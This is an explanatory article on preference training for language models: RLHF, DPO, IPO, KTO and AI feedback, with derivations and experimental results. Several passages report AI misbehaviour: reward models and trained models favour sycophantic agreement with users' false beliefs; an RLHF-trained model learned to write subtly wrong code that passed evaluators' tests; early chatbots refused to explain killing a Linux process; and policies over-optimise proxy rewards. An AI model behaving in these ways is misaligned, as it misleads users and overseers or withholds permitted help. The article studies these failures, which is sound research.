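# Direct preference optimization and AI feedback as alternatives to RLHF

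## How preference training works and where it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Chatbot developers use it to turn a language model that continues text into one that answers questions in a way people like. They ask people to compare answers, fit a second model to those choices, and train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Alternatives include direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses neither a second model nor reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model compares the answers instead of people. Researchers disagree about whether such changes affect the values the trained model learns or only the cost of training.

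The approach was applied to Atari games and simulated robots before it was applied to language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of short stretches of behaviour from these environments. The agents learned complex tasks from these choices without access to the game's reward, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions.

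### The pipeline

After pretraining alone, a model just continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained with RLHF and related methods, gives his name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

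Developers start with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate them. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT followed, used about 10,000 examples for this step. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference model, which later training should not move too far from. The copy that continues training is called the policy, which means the language model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

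Next, the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater marks the better one, producing a preference pair. Comparing answers is easier than writing an ideal one, and qualities such as tone have no single correct version to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements. A user asks who the South African president is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma", but the rater prefers the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking recent sources. The label records only that choice, so it doesn't show whether the rater preferred the answer for its accuracy, its length or its polite caveat.

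To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden reward and the gap between two rewards sets the odds of preferring one answer to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r(x,y)$ is the reward of answer $y$, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. The answer with the higher reward has about a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and about 88% if the gap is 2.

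The reward model is a separate network, typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs, where $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ is the losing one and $\phi$ is the network's adjustable parameters. The loss falls as the winning answer's score rises relative to the losing one's. Because the loss depends only on this difference, adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves it unchanged. Liu and colleagues point out that pairwise data therefore cannot determine the absolute level of reward. A rater who picks the less wrong of two wrong answers produces the same kind of label as one who picks the better of two good ones.

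Finally the policy learns to score well. The RLHF objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set it out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward when prompts $x$ come from a dataset $D$ and the policy $\pi$ writes the answers. The second is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the average of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over the policy's own answers. The divergence grows when the policy puts probability on answers that are unlikely under the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the weight $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers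 on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

Because text consists of discrete words, developers cannot differentiate this objective directly, so they use reinforcement learning. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples answers from the current policy and makes the better-than-expected ones more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how much each update can change the policy. By 2026, leading developers had added many other stages, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. According to Lambert, preference training remains the stage for style and for subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

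### What the alternatives replace

The alternatives are appealing largely for practical reasons. PPO usually involves four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model, which predicts the reward still to come at each point in an answer. The policy also has to write new answers throughout training, which is slow. Rafailov and colleagues describe the procedure as complex and often unstable. Some of this burden can be reduced while still using reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, drops the value model and instead compares several answers to the same prompt with one another.

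Human labels are the other expense. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a judgement by a strong language model costs less than a cent. Labels also lose value over time, because they work best when the compared answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one (loosely, on-policy data). A developer therefore cannot simply buy one large set and reuse it for years.

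Direct methods, such as DPO and its variants IPO and KTO, reduce computation by training the policy on feedback data without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. AI feedback lowers the cost of labelling by replacing the human rater with an AI labeller, a language model instructed to compare or score answers. The rest of the pipeline can stay the same. Developers can also combine the two approaches.

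| | RLHF | Direct method | RLAIF | Direct method with AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the answers | Human raters | Human raters | AI labeller | AI labeller |
| Where the reward sits | Separate reward model | Implicit in the policy | Separate reward model | Implicit in the policy |
| How the policy learns | Reinforcement learning | Directly from feedback data | Reinforcement learning | Directly from feedback data |

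### Four places where alignment can fail

The efficiency gains from replacing RLHF are easy to measure, but judging whether a replacement also affects alignment requires knowing how preference training goes wrong. It can do so in four ways. The labels may record what raters like rather than what is true or good. The reward model is only a proxy for the judgements behind the labels. What the model learns may generalise poorly beyond the labelled data. Nobody can inspect the learned reward to see what it scores highly. A replacement that changes any of these also changes the trained model's alignment, for better or worse, while one that changes none of them affects only efficiency.

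Problems with the labels show most clearly in sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's belief even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, added a user's mistaken belief, such as a tentative wrong guess, to factual questions. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then sampled several answers per prompt from a language model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from a larger sample made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where agreement earned more reward, and less sycophantic where correction did.

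Their mathematics explains the pattern. Let $g(x,y)$ equal 1 if an answer endorses the user's mistake and 0 if it does not. When the KL penalty is heavy and the policy moves only a little, the best policy under the RLHF objective differs from the reference model by approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g(x,y),\, r(x,y)\big)$$

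The left side is the change in how often the model endorses the mistake. The right side is the covariance between endorsing and reward among the reference model's answers, so training increases agreement whenever agreeing answers tend to score higher. The formula has no term for the training algorithm, so any method that reaches the same optimum with the same reward will produce the same change. The link to the raters is less direct, because the experiments start from finished reward models and the proof that biased comparisons produce a biased reward assumes unlimited data. Shapira and colleagues nevertheless take their analysis as support for feedback from explicit rules or from models, which might avoid the raters' bias.

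Raters can also miss errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared people's judgements of a model's answers with known correct labels, before and after RLHF. On programming tasks, the model trained with RLHF wrote partly wrong programs that still passed every test the evaluators had written. These programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. The model learned this from ordinary rater approval, although nobody had intended to train it to deceive.

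More fundamentally, a label may not reflect any preference at all. People answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and they make up preferences on the spot. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters do the same, especially on questions of value. One rater may also read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. In tests on the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The supposed human verdict therefore depends heavily on a choice about data cleaning, although this does not prove the remaining annotators right. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer probably reflect stable preferences.

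Even with perfect labels, the reward model would still be an estimate. Over-optimisation happens when training optimises against that estimate too hard, so that the measured reward keeps rising while true quality falls. In the classic study of this effect, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, because enough human labels would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which was not used to train the policy.

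The gold score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning it followed the curve $R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the gold score started falling later, and more training data also helped. The KL penalty stopped the policy sooner, much as ending the run early would have, but did not improve the gold score at a given $d$, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that collecting fresh labels and refitting the reward model $k$ times during training would add $b\,d\log k$ to the final score. This matters for any method that learns from one fixed set of pairs, because such a method collects no fresh labels. The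 models were small by later standards, and because the gold model counts as the truth, the experiment cannot measure any difference between what raters choose and what they want.

Over-optimisation is partly a failure of generalisation. If longer answers are better throughout the labelled data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then shift towards answers longer than any a rater has judged. The policy can also overgeneralise. For example, early safety-trained chatbots refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way of stopping a program. Lambert attributes such refusals more to the developers' data guidelines and deployment settings than to the training method.

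The training method can matter, however. Lambert reports an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which models learned to navigate city streets with compass directions and then had to use left and right. Reinforcement learning raised per-step accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. Lambert also describes later work by Shenfeld and colleagues on a related advantage of reinforcement learning, which is that it erodes earlier skills less. The decisive factor was whether the training answers came from the policy itself. Both studies compared reinforcement learning with imitation of fixed examples, so they don't establish how DPO would perform, but they give a reason to expect that training on a fixed dataset could generalise differently even when the labels are the same.

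The last problem is that a learned reward comes without an explanation. A standard reward model returns a single score, from which developers cannot tell whether an answer scored well because it was accurate, long or flattering to the user, or whether the raters had disagreed. Developers can still test a separate reward model by giving it matched sets of answers that agree with or correct the user, as Shapira and colleagues did, but such tests catch only the faults that someone has thought to look for. A direct method leaves no separate reward model to test, although developers can still calculate an implicit reward from the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to an answer. An AI labeller can write out reasons for its choices, but those reasons may not match what produced the choices.

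## The case that direct preference optimization changes only the cost

DPO and RLHF can start from the same preference pairs, and both rely on the Bradley-Terry model and the RLHF objective. A known formula gives the policy that maximises this objective for any reward. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by rearranging that formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. If both methods produce the same policy, they also produce the same faults and differ only in what the training costs.

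### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, works through the derivation line by line. For a single prompt $x$, the RLHF objective is the average of $r(x,y) - \beta\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over the policy's answers. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the task of maximising this into the task of minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

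The denominator is the reference model's probability for an answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products do not generally add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

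The quantity to minimise then equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy does not affect the second term, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

Nobody can calculate $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues instead took logarithms and solved for the reward:

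$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward. The second still contains $Z(x)$, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, the term cancels. If $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$ are the implicit rewards of the two answers, the probability that a person prefers the first is

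$$\sigma(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)$$

Both implicit rewards come from the probabilities of the best policy and the reference model, so this formula links people's choices directly to the best policy. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, which gives each answer the implicit reward

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

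Training then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each preference pair, the DPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

The DPO loss is the loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. To calculate it, a developer needs only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the two answers. The policy generates no text during training. Lambert adds that computing the reference model's probabilities in advance halves peak memory use.

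Each training step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The bracket on the right raises the winning answer's probability and lowers the losing answer's. The logistic factor in front sets the strength of this update. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. If the losing answer's implicit reward is higher by 2, the weight rises to about 0.88, and if the winning answer's is higher by 2, it falls to about 0.12. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

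Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form $\beta\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ for some policy $\pi$. Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class gives this form. Under those assumptions, replacing a separate reward network with a ratio of probabilities doesn't limit which choices can be predicted or which optimal policies can be represented.

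DPO can therefore represent any preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model. But the theorem covers all possible policies, so it does not guarantee that a given network can represent the right one, or that a limited set of preference pairs can identify it.

### A worked example

Suppose that 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward exceeds B's by $\log(0.8/0.2) = \log 4$, or about 1.39. According to the formula for $\pi^*$, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by $e^{1.39/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.5, that factor is $4^2 = 16$.

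DPO gives the same factor. If 80% of the labels favour A, the average loss is lowest when the policy's implicit rewards predict that A wins 80% of the time. That happens when the policy multiplies the reference model's odds by 16.

How much this achieves depends on the starting point. Reference odds of 1:4 become 4:1, so the model now usually gives the answer that people prefer. Odds of 1:100 become only 16:100, and B remains about six times as likely as A. A lighter penalty allows a larger change:

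| Reference odds of A to B | Optimum with β = 0.5 (factor 16) | Optimum with β = 0.25 (factor 256) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:4 | 4:1 | 64:1 |
| 1:100 | 16:100 | 256:100 |

### The original experiments

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. Their most controlled experiment trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier provided the true reward and labelled the preference pairs. Over 22 training runs with different settings, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly. Both methods had the same objective, so PPO must have fallen short of the best policy, and DPO did better because it optimised that objective more effectively.

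The experimenters used GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. PPO's results worsened sharply at high temperatures, while DPO's worsened less. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with these judges about as often as they agreed with one another.

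The same two models then summarised news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, which neither had trained on. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons and PPO's in 26%, although PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit prompts. Rafailov and colleagues called this initial evidence that DPO generalises as well as PPO and asked for more comprehensive study.

The dialogue experiment provides little evidence about RLHF. The team found no prompt or temperature that made a publicly available PPO model outperform its base model, Pythia-2.8B. As a rough substitute for PPO, they sampled 128 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO matched or beat this method with far less computation.

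These results made DPO a credible replacement for RLHF on small models. They are weaker evidence that the two methods teach the same thing, because a win rate measures only how often a judge prefers a model's answers. Two models with equal win rates could still differ in how often they flatter users or how they behave on unfamiliar prompts.

### From the 2023 debate to current use

DPO caught on slowly. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF when DPO appeared in May 2023, and that finding suitable data and settings for it took until the autumn. Learning rates had to be surprisingly low. The first popular success was Zephyr-β, an open chat model released that October. The Allen Institute for AI then showed with Tülu 2 that DPO worked on a model with 70 billion parameters.

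These successes set off a dispute over whether preference training needed reinforcement learning. Lambert, who had worked on Tülu 2, described the dispute at the time in the Interconnects article *Do we need RL for RLHF?* The researcher Raj Ammanabrolu argued that DPO was poorly suited to initial training on real data because the model doesn't explore new answers or receive a reward for them. DPO's developers responded with explanations and new experiments. In one comparison, DPO and two variants designed to limit overfitting had similar win rates.

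Some evidence favoured reinforcement learning. Starling's developers saw no significant gain from a preliminary DPO run, but their starting model had already been through another kind of preference training. Nvidia reported a slight edge for PPO, but it ran DPO with a learning rate of 9e-6, about 18 times the 5e-7 typical of successful runs. Lambert considered neither result conclusive. Lambert attributed the breakthroughs of Zephyr and Tülu 2 to better data and a search for good settings, and thought DPO helped mainly by being easy to implement.

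Developers of larger models soon adopted DPO too, including Meta for Llama 3 Instruct and Nvidia for Nemotron-4 340B. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert judges that direct methods perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but are still widely used because they make it quick to test new data. *Lecture 6* says that DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that it rarely comes up in discussions of the most advanced systems.

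By then DPO was often one of several training stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pipeline that runs supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In many of its preference pairs, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the winning answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the losing one. Training the model further to imitate the winning answers lowered its scores on every evaluation task, whereas DPO on the pairs greatly improved its mathematics and coding. Running DPO before reinforcement learning gave the best overall results. This differs from the use Rafailov and colleagues had in mind, because the labels on these pairs record which model wrote each answer, not which answer a person preferred.

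Reports from 2026 describe several arrangements:

- The developers of *Thomson* (2026) run two DPO stages before reinforcement learning, because DPO prepares the policy at much lower cost.
- *Ministral 3* (2026) places an online form of DPO after reinforcement learning. The current policy writes new answers and a reward model scores them.
- *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) also describes online DPO. If the reward model is only 55% confident that one answer is better, the policy learns a correspondingly weak preference.
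- The developers in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reused Olmo 3's preference data, and DPO at first made their model worse than the fine-tuned version. The model sends each piece of text to a few of its many subnetworks, and a mechanism that spreads the work evenly was disrupting these routes. DPO improved the model once they switched the mechanism off.

These examples show that DPO is still used, but not how widely. DPO saves less compute in its online versions, which keep its loss but bring back the reward model and the generation of new answers, two of the parts of RLHF that DPO originally removed.

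Olmo 3 also offers some evidence on whether data or method shapes what a model learns. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on pairs judged by a GPT model produced less sycophancy than training only on pairs from a large and a small model. Changing the preference data therefore changed the amount of sycophancy while the method stayed the same, as the cost-only view would predict. A full test would also train a model with RLHF on the same pairs.

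### Is the equivalence only conditional?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, dispute the mathematical case itself. They argue that DPO and RLHF share an objective only if the best RLHF policy gives each preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward between the two answers, this requires

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta} > 0$$

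The condition fails if the reference model is too strongly biased towards the rejected answer. Yang and colleagues say that DPO then optimizes for an advantage relative to the reference model, whereas RLHF optimizes for absolute alignment with people's preferences.

The worked example with reference odds of 1:100 is such a case. The first term is $\log(1/100)$, about −4.6, and the second is $\log 16$, about 2.8, so the sum is negative. DPO's optimum favours B at 16:100, but so does RLHF's, because both come from the same formula. Yang and colleagues accept in their appendices that RLHF would also favour the rejected answer here, and that DPO's substitution of the policy for the reward is valid whether or not the condition holds.

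Their proof that the objectives nevertheless diverge depends on every label for a pair favouring the same answer, A. They take the best RLHF policy, shift it slightly further towards A and show that the DPO loss falls. If one label in five favours B, as in the example, the same shift raises the loss. If all the labels favour A, the shift lowers the loss even when their condition is satisfied. The proof therefore shows a problem with one-sided labels, which also motivates IPO, but does not show that the reference model's bias makes the two methods differ.

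Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, had already derived the same condition for DPO while allowing for disagreement among raters. If a share $p$ of people prefers A, their Theorem 4.3 states that DPO's optimum favours B whenever

$$p^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x) < (1-p)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)$$

With 80% agreement and a $\beta$ of 0.5, this happens when the reference odds of A are below 1:16. Ethayarajh and colleagues present the result as a reason to prefer their own method, KTO, whose updates under default settings raise the majority answer's probability relative to the minority's. DPO also does this when it moves the odds from 1:100 to 16:100. The theorem does not prove that KTO would end up favouring A.

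At the exact optimum, the KL penalty keeps B ahead, and RLHF and DPO share that penalty. Halving $\beta$ to 0.25 would put A ahead under either method, but it would also let the policy move further from the reference model. Yang and colleagues reply that developers can diagnose the problem more easily in RLHF, because DPO's loss keeps falling despite the problem. Yet calculating that loss already requires the policy's probability for each answer, so a developer can check which answer the policy favours with almost no extra computation.

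Yang and colleagues also found that their condition failed for 45.5% of preference pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a $\beta$ of 0.1. Many of these failures may reflect length or wording more than bad values. An answer's log-probability is a sum over all its words and word fragments, so a longer answer tends to have a much lower probability than a shorter one, whatever its quality. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, propose a measure closer to what DPO's loss rewards, which is how often training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the other answer's, compared with the reference model. They stress that a policy can do well on this measure while still giving the preferred answer the lower probability, and that doing well on it does not by itself show that the policy's answers are better.

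The rest of the objection concerns training before it reaches the optimum. DPO gives a pair less weight as the policy moves towards the preferred answer, even if the policy still favours the rejected one. In the 1:100 case, the weight on a label for A starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.09 by the time the odds are even. When raters disagree, this decline makes training stop in the right place, because the updates from the two kinds of label cancel out at 16:100. When every label favours A, there are no opposing updates, but the declining weight slows progress, and a training run of ordinary length may end with B still ahead.

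To test this, Yang and colleagues damaged reference models by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset. They then trained on the remaining pairs with DPO or their own method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), which adds a margin to DPO's loss to push the policy harder toward preferred answers. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of answers to everyday requests, length-corrected win rates were 15% to 17% for DPO and 24% to 28% for CPO. During training, more pairs stayed in the state where the policy had improved on the reference model but still favoured the rejected answer under DPO than under CPO.

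CPO thus performs better than DPO from a bad starting point. But its margin is designed to push the policy beyond the RLHF optimum, and the experiment did not run RLHF from the same damaged models, so it cannot show whether RLHF would have recovered any better than DPO.

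## The case that removing the reward model changes what is learned

DPO's derivation shows that it has the same optimum as RLHF, but real training uses a limited set of preference pairs and usually stops before reaching any optimum. Critics of the view that removing the reward model only lowers the cost of training mostly accept the derivation. They argue that when data is limited and training stops early, a separate reward model changes the result, especially for answers the data doesn't cover. Some have also designed direct methods with a different optimum from RLHF's.

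### IPO and one-sided labels

Preference datasets often hold a single label per pair, so the preferred answer has won every recorded comparison. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO's optimum then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, however strong the KL penalty is. This is because, under the Bradley-Terry model, answer A can be certain to beat answer B only if the gap between their rewards is infinite. It can happen even when people disagree, since if 80% of people prefer A, three raters will all choose it about half the time.

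The same labels would also push a reward model's scores apart without limit, but in practice developers regularise the reward model. This keeps the gap finite and lets the KL penalty hold the policy near the reference model. Azar and colleagues argue that DPO, which has no reward model, loses this protection.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), starts from a more general objective:

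$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\ y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $p(y\succ y')$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$, $\mu$ is the policy that generated the answers in the dataset, and $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\log[q/(1-q)]$, and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the optimum is the same as for RLHF and DPO. Log-odds have no upper limit, and raising an answer's chance of being preferred from 99% to 99.75% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 80%. IPO replaces the log-odds with the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1.

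For each pair, the IPO loss is proportional to

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The difference between the two logarithms measures how far training has moved the odds towards the winner. The loss is lowest when this difference equals $1/(2\tau)$, and it rises if the policy goes further. With $\tau$ at 0.5 the target is 1, so the odds of A rise by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. If the odds started even, A ends up with a probability of about 73%, whereas DPO's optimum would give it 100%. If only 80% of the labels favour A, the factor is about 1.8, compared with 16 for DPO in the earlier example. A smaller $\tau$ would raise IPO's factor, but the two methods would still respond differently to how strongly people agree.

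Against this case, Azar and colleagues also prove that DPO and RLHF share an optimum even when people's choices violate the Bradley-Terry model, provided that some finite reward fits the choices best. One-sided labels break this condition, and the outcome then depends on regularisation and on when training stops. Developers can stop DPO early as well. Their experiments used toy problems with three or four possible answers. In the 2023 dispute over reinforcement learning, DPO had similar win rates to two variants designed to limit overfitting.

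### KTO and single labels

In Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), the method of Ethayarajh and colleagues, each training example is a prompt and one answer labelled good or bad, so the method doesn't need pairs of answers. It is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and are more sensitive to losses.

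Let $r$ be the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of the answer. KTO gives the answer the value

$$v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if it is bad}\end{cases}$$

and minimises the average of $\lambda_D - v$ over good answers and $\lambda_U - v$ over bad ones. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each kind of answer counts. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Because sampling new answers is slow, KTO estimates it by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. If the policy raises the probability of good answers crudely, $z_0$ rises too and cancels the gain.

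KTO maximises a different quantity from the RLHF objective. Its value function flattens at both ends, so an example far from the reference point has little influence. The slope of the sigmoid $\sigma$ is 0.25 at the reference point and about 0.018 at a distance of 4. DPO instead gives the most weight to the pairs its implicit reward misranks most. KTO's near-disregard for such examples helps if they are mislabelled, but it can also keep the policy from learning something true and hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to work better on clean, consistent preferences and KTO on noisy or contradictory ones.

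The KTO experiments used Pythia and Llama models from about 1 billion to 30 billion parameters and split each preference pair into one good and one bad example. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without fine-tuning, it beat DPO on the Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama, KTO still outperformed DPO when up to 90% of the good examples were removed and $\lambda_D$ was raised to compensate.

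The largest difference came on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. A model based on Mistral 7B scored 53.5 after KTO and 40.0 after DPO on the same dataset. When the experimenters replaced KTO's value function with one shaped like DPO's, the score fell to 42.5. So the shape of the loss can change what a model learns from the same labels, at least for mathematical skill. The experiments provide less evidence about values, and they don't show that DPO did worse because it lacked a learned reward. A PPO-style method that gave preferred answers a reward of +1 and rejected answers −1 matched DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter Llama.

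### Over-optimisation in direct methods

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that methods with no separate reward model can still over-optimise. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using the direct methods DPO, IPO and SLiC, the last of which stops widening the gap between two answers once it reaches a set margin. They ran each method with seven strengths of KL penalty and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

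As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. Under a light penalty, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to RLHF also described these results well. The smallest models deteriorated soonest. IPO was less prone to the problem than DPO or SLiC, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline, which supports the case for its fixed target.

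The loss in a direct method constrains only the answers in the data, so the policy can still go wrong without a separate reward model to exploit. Suppose one rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and neither sees a third answer, C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that splits all its probability evenly between A and B therefore has the same loss as one that puts nearly all of it on C and splits the rest evenly between A and B.

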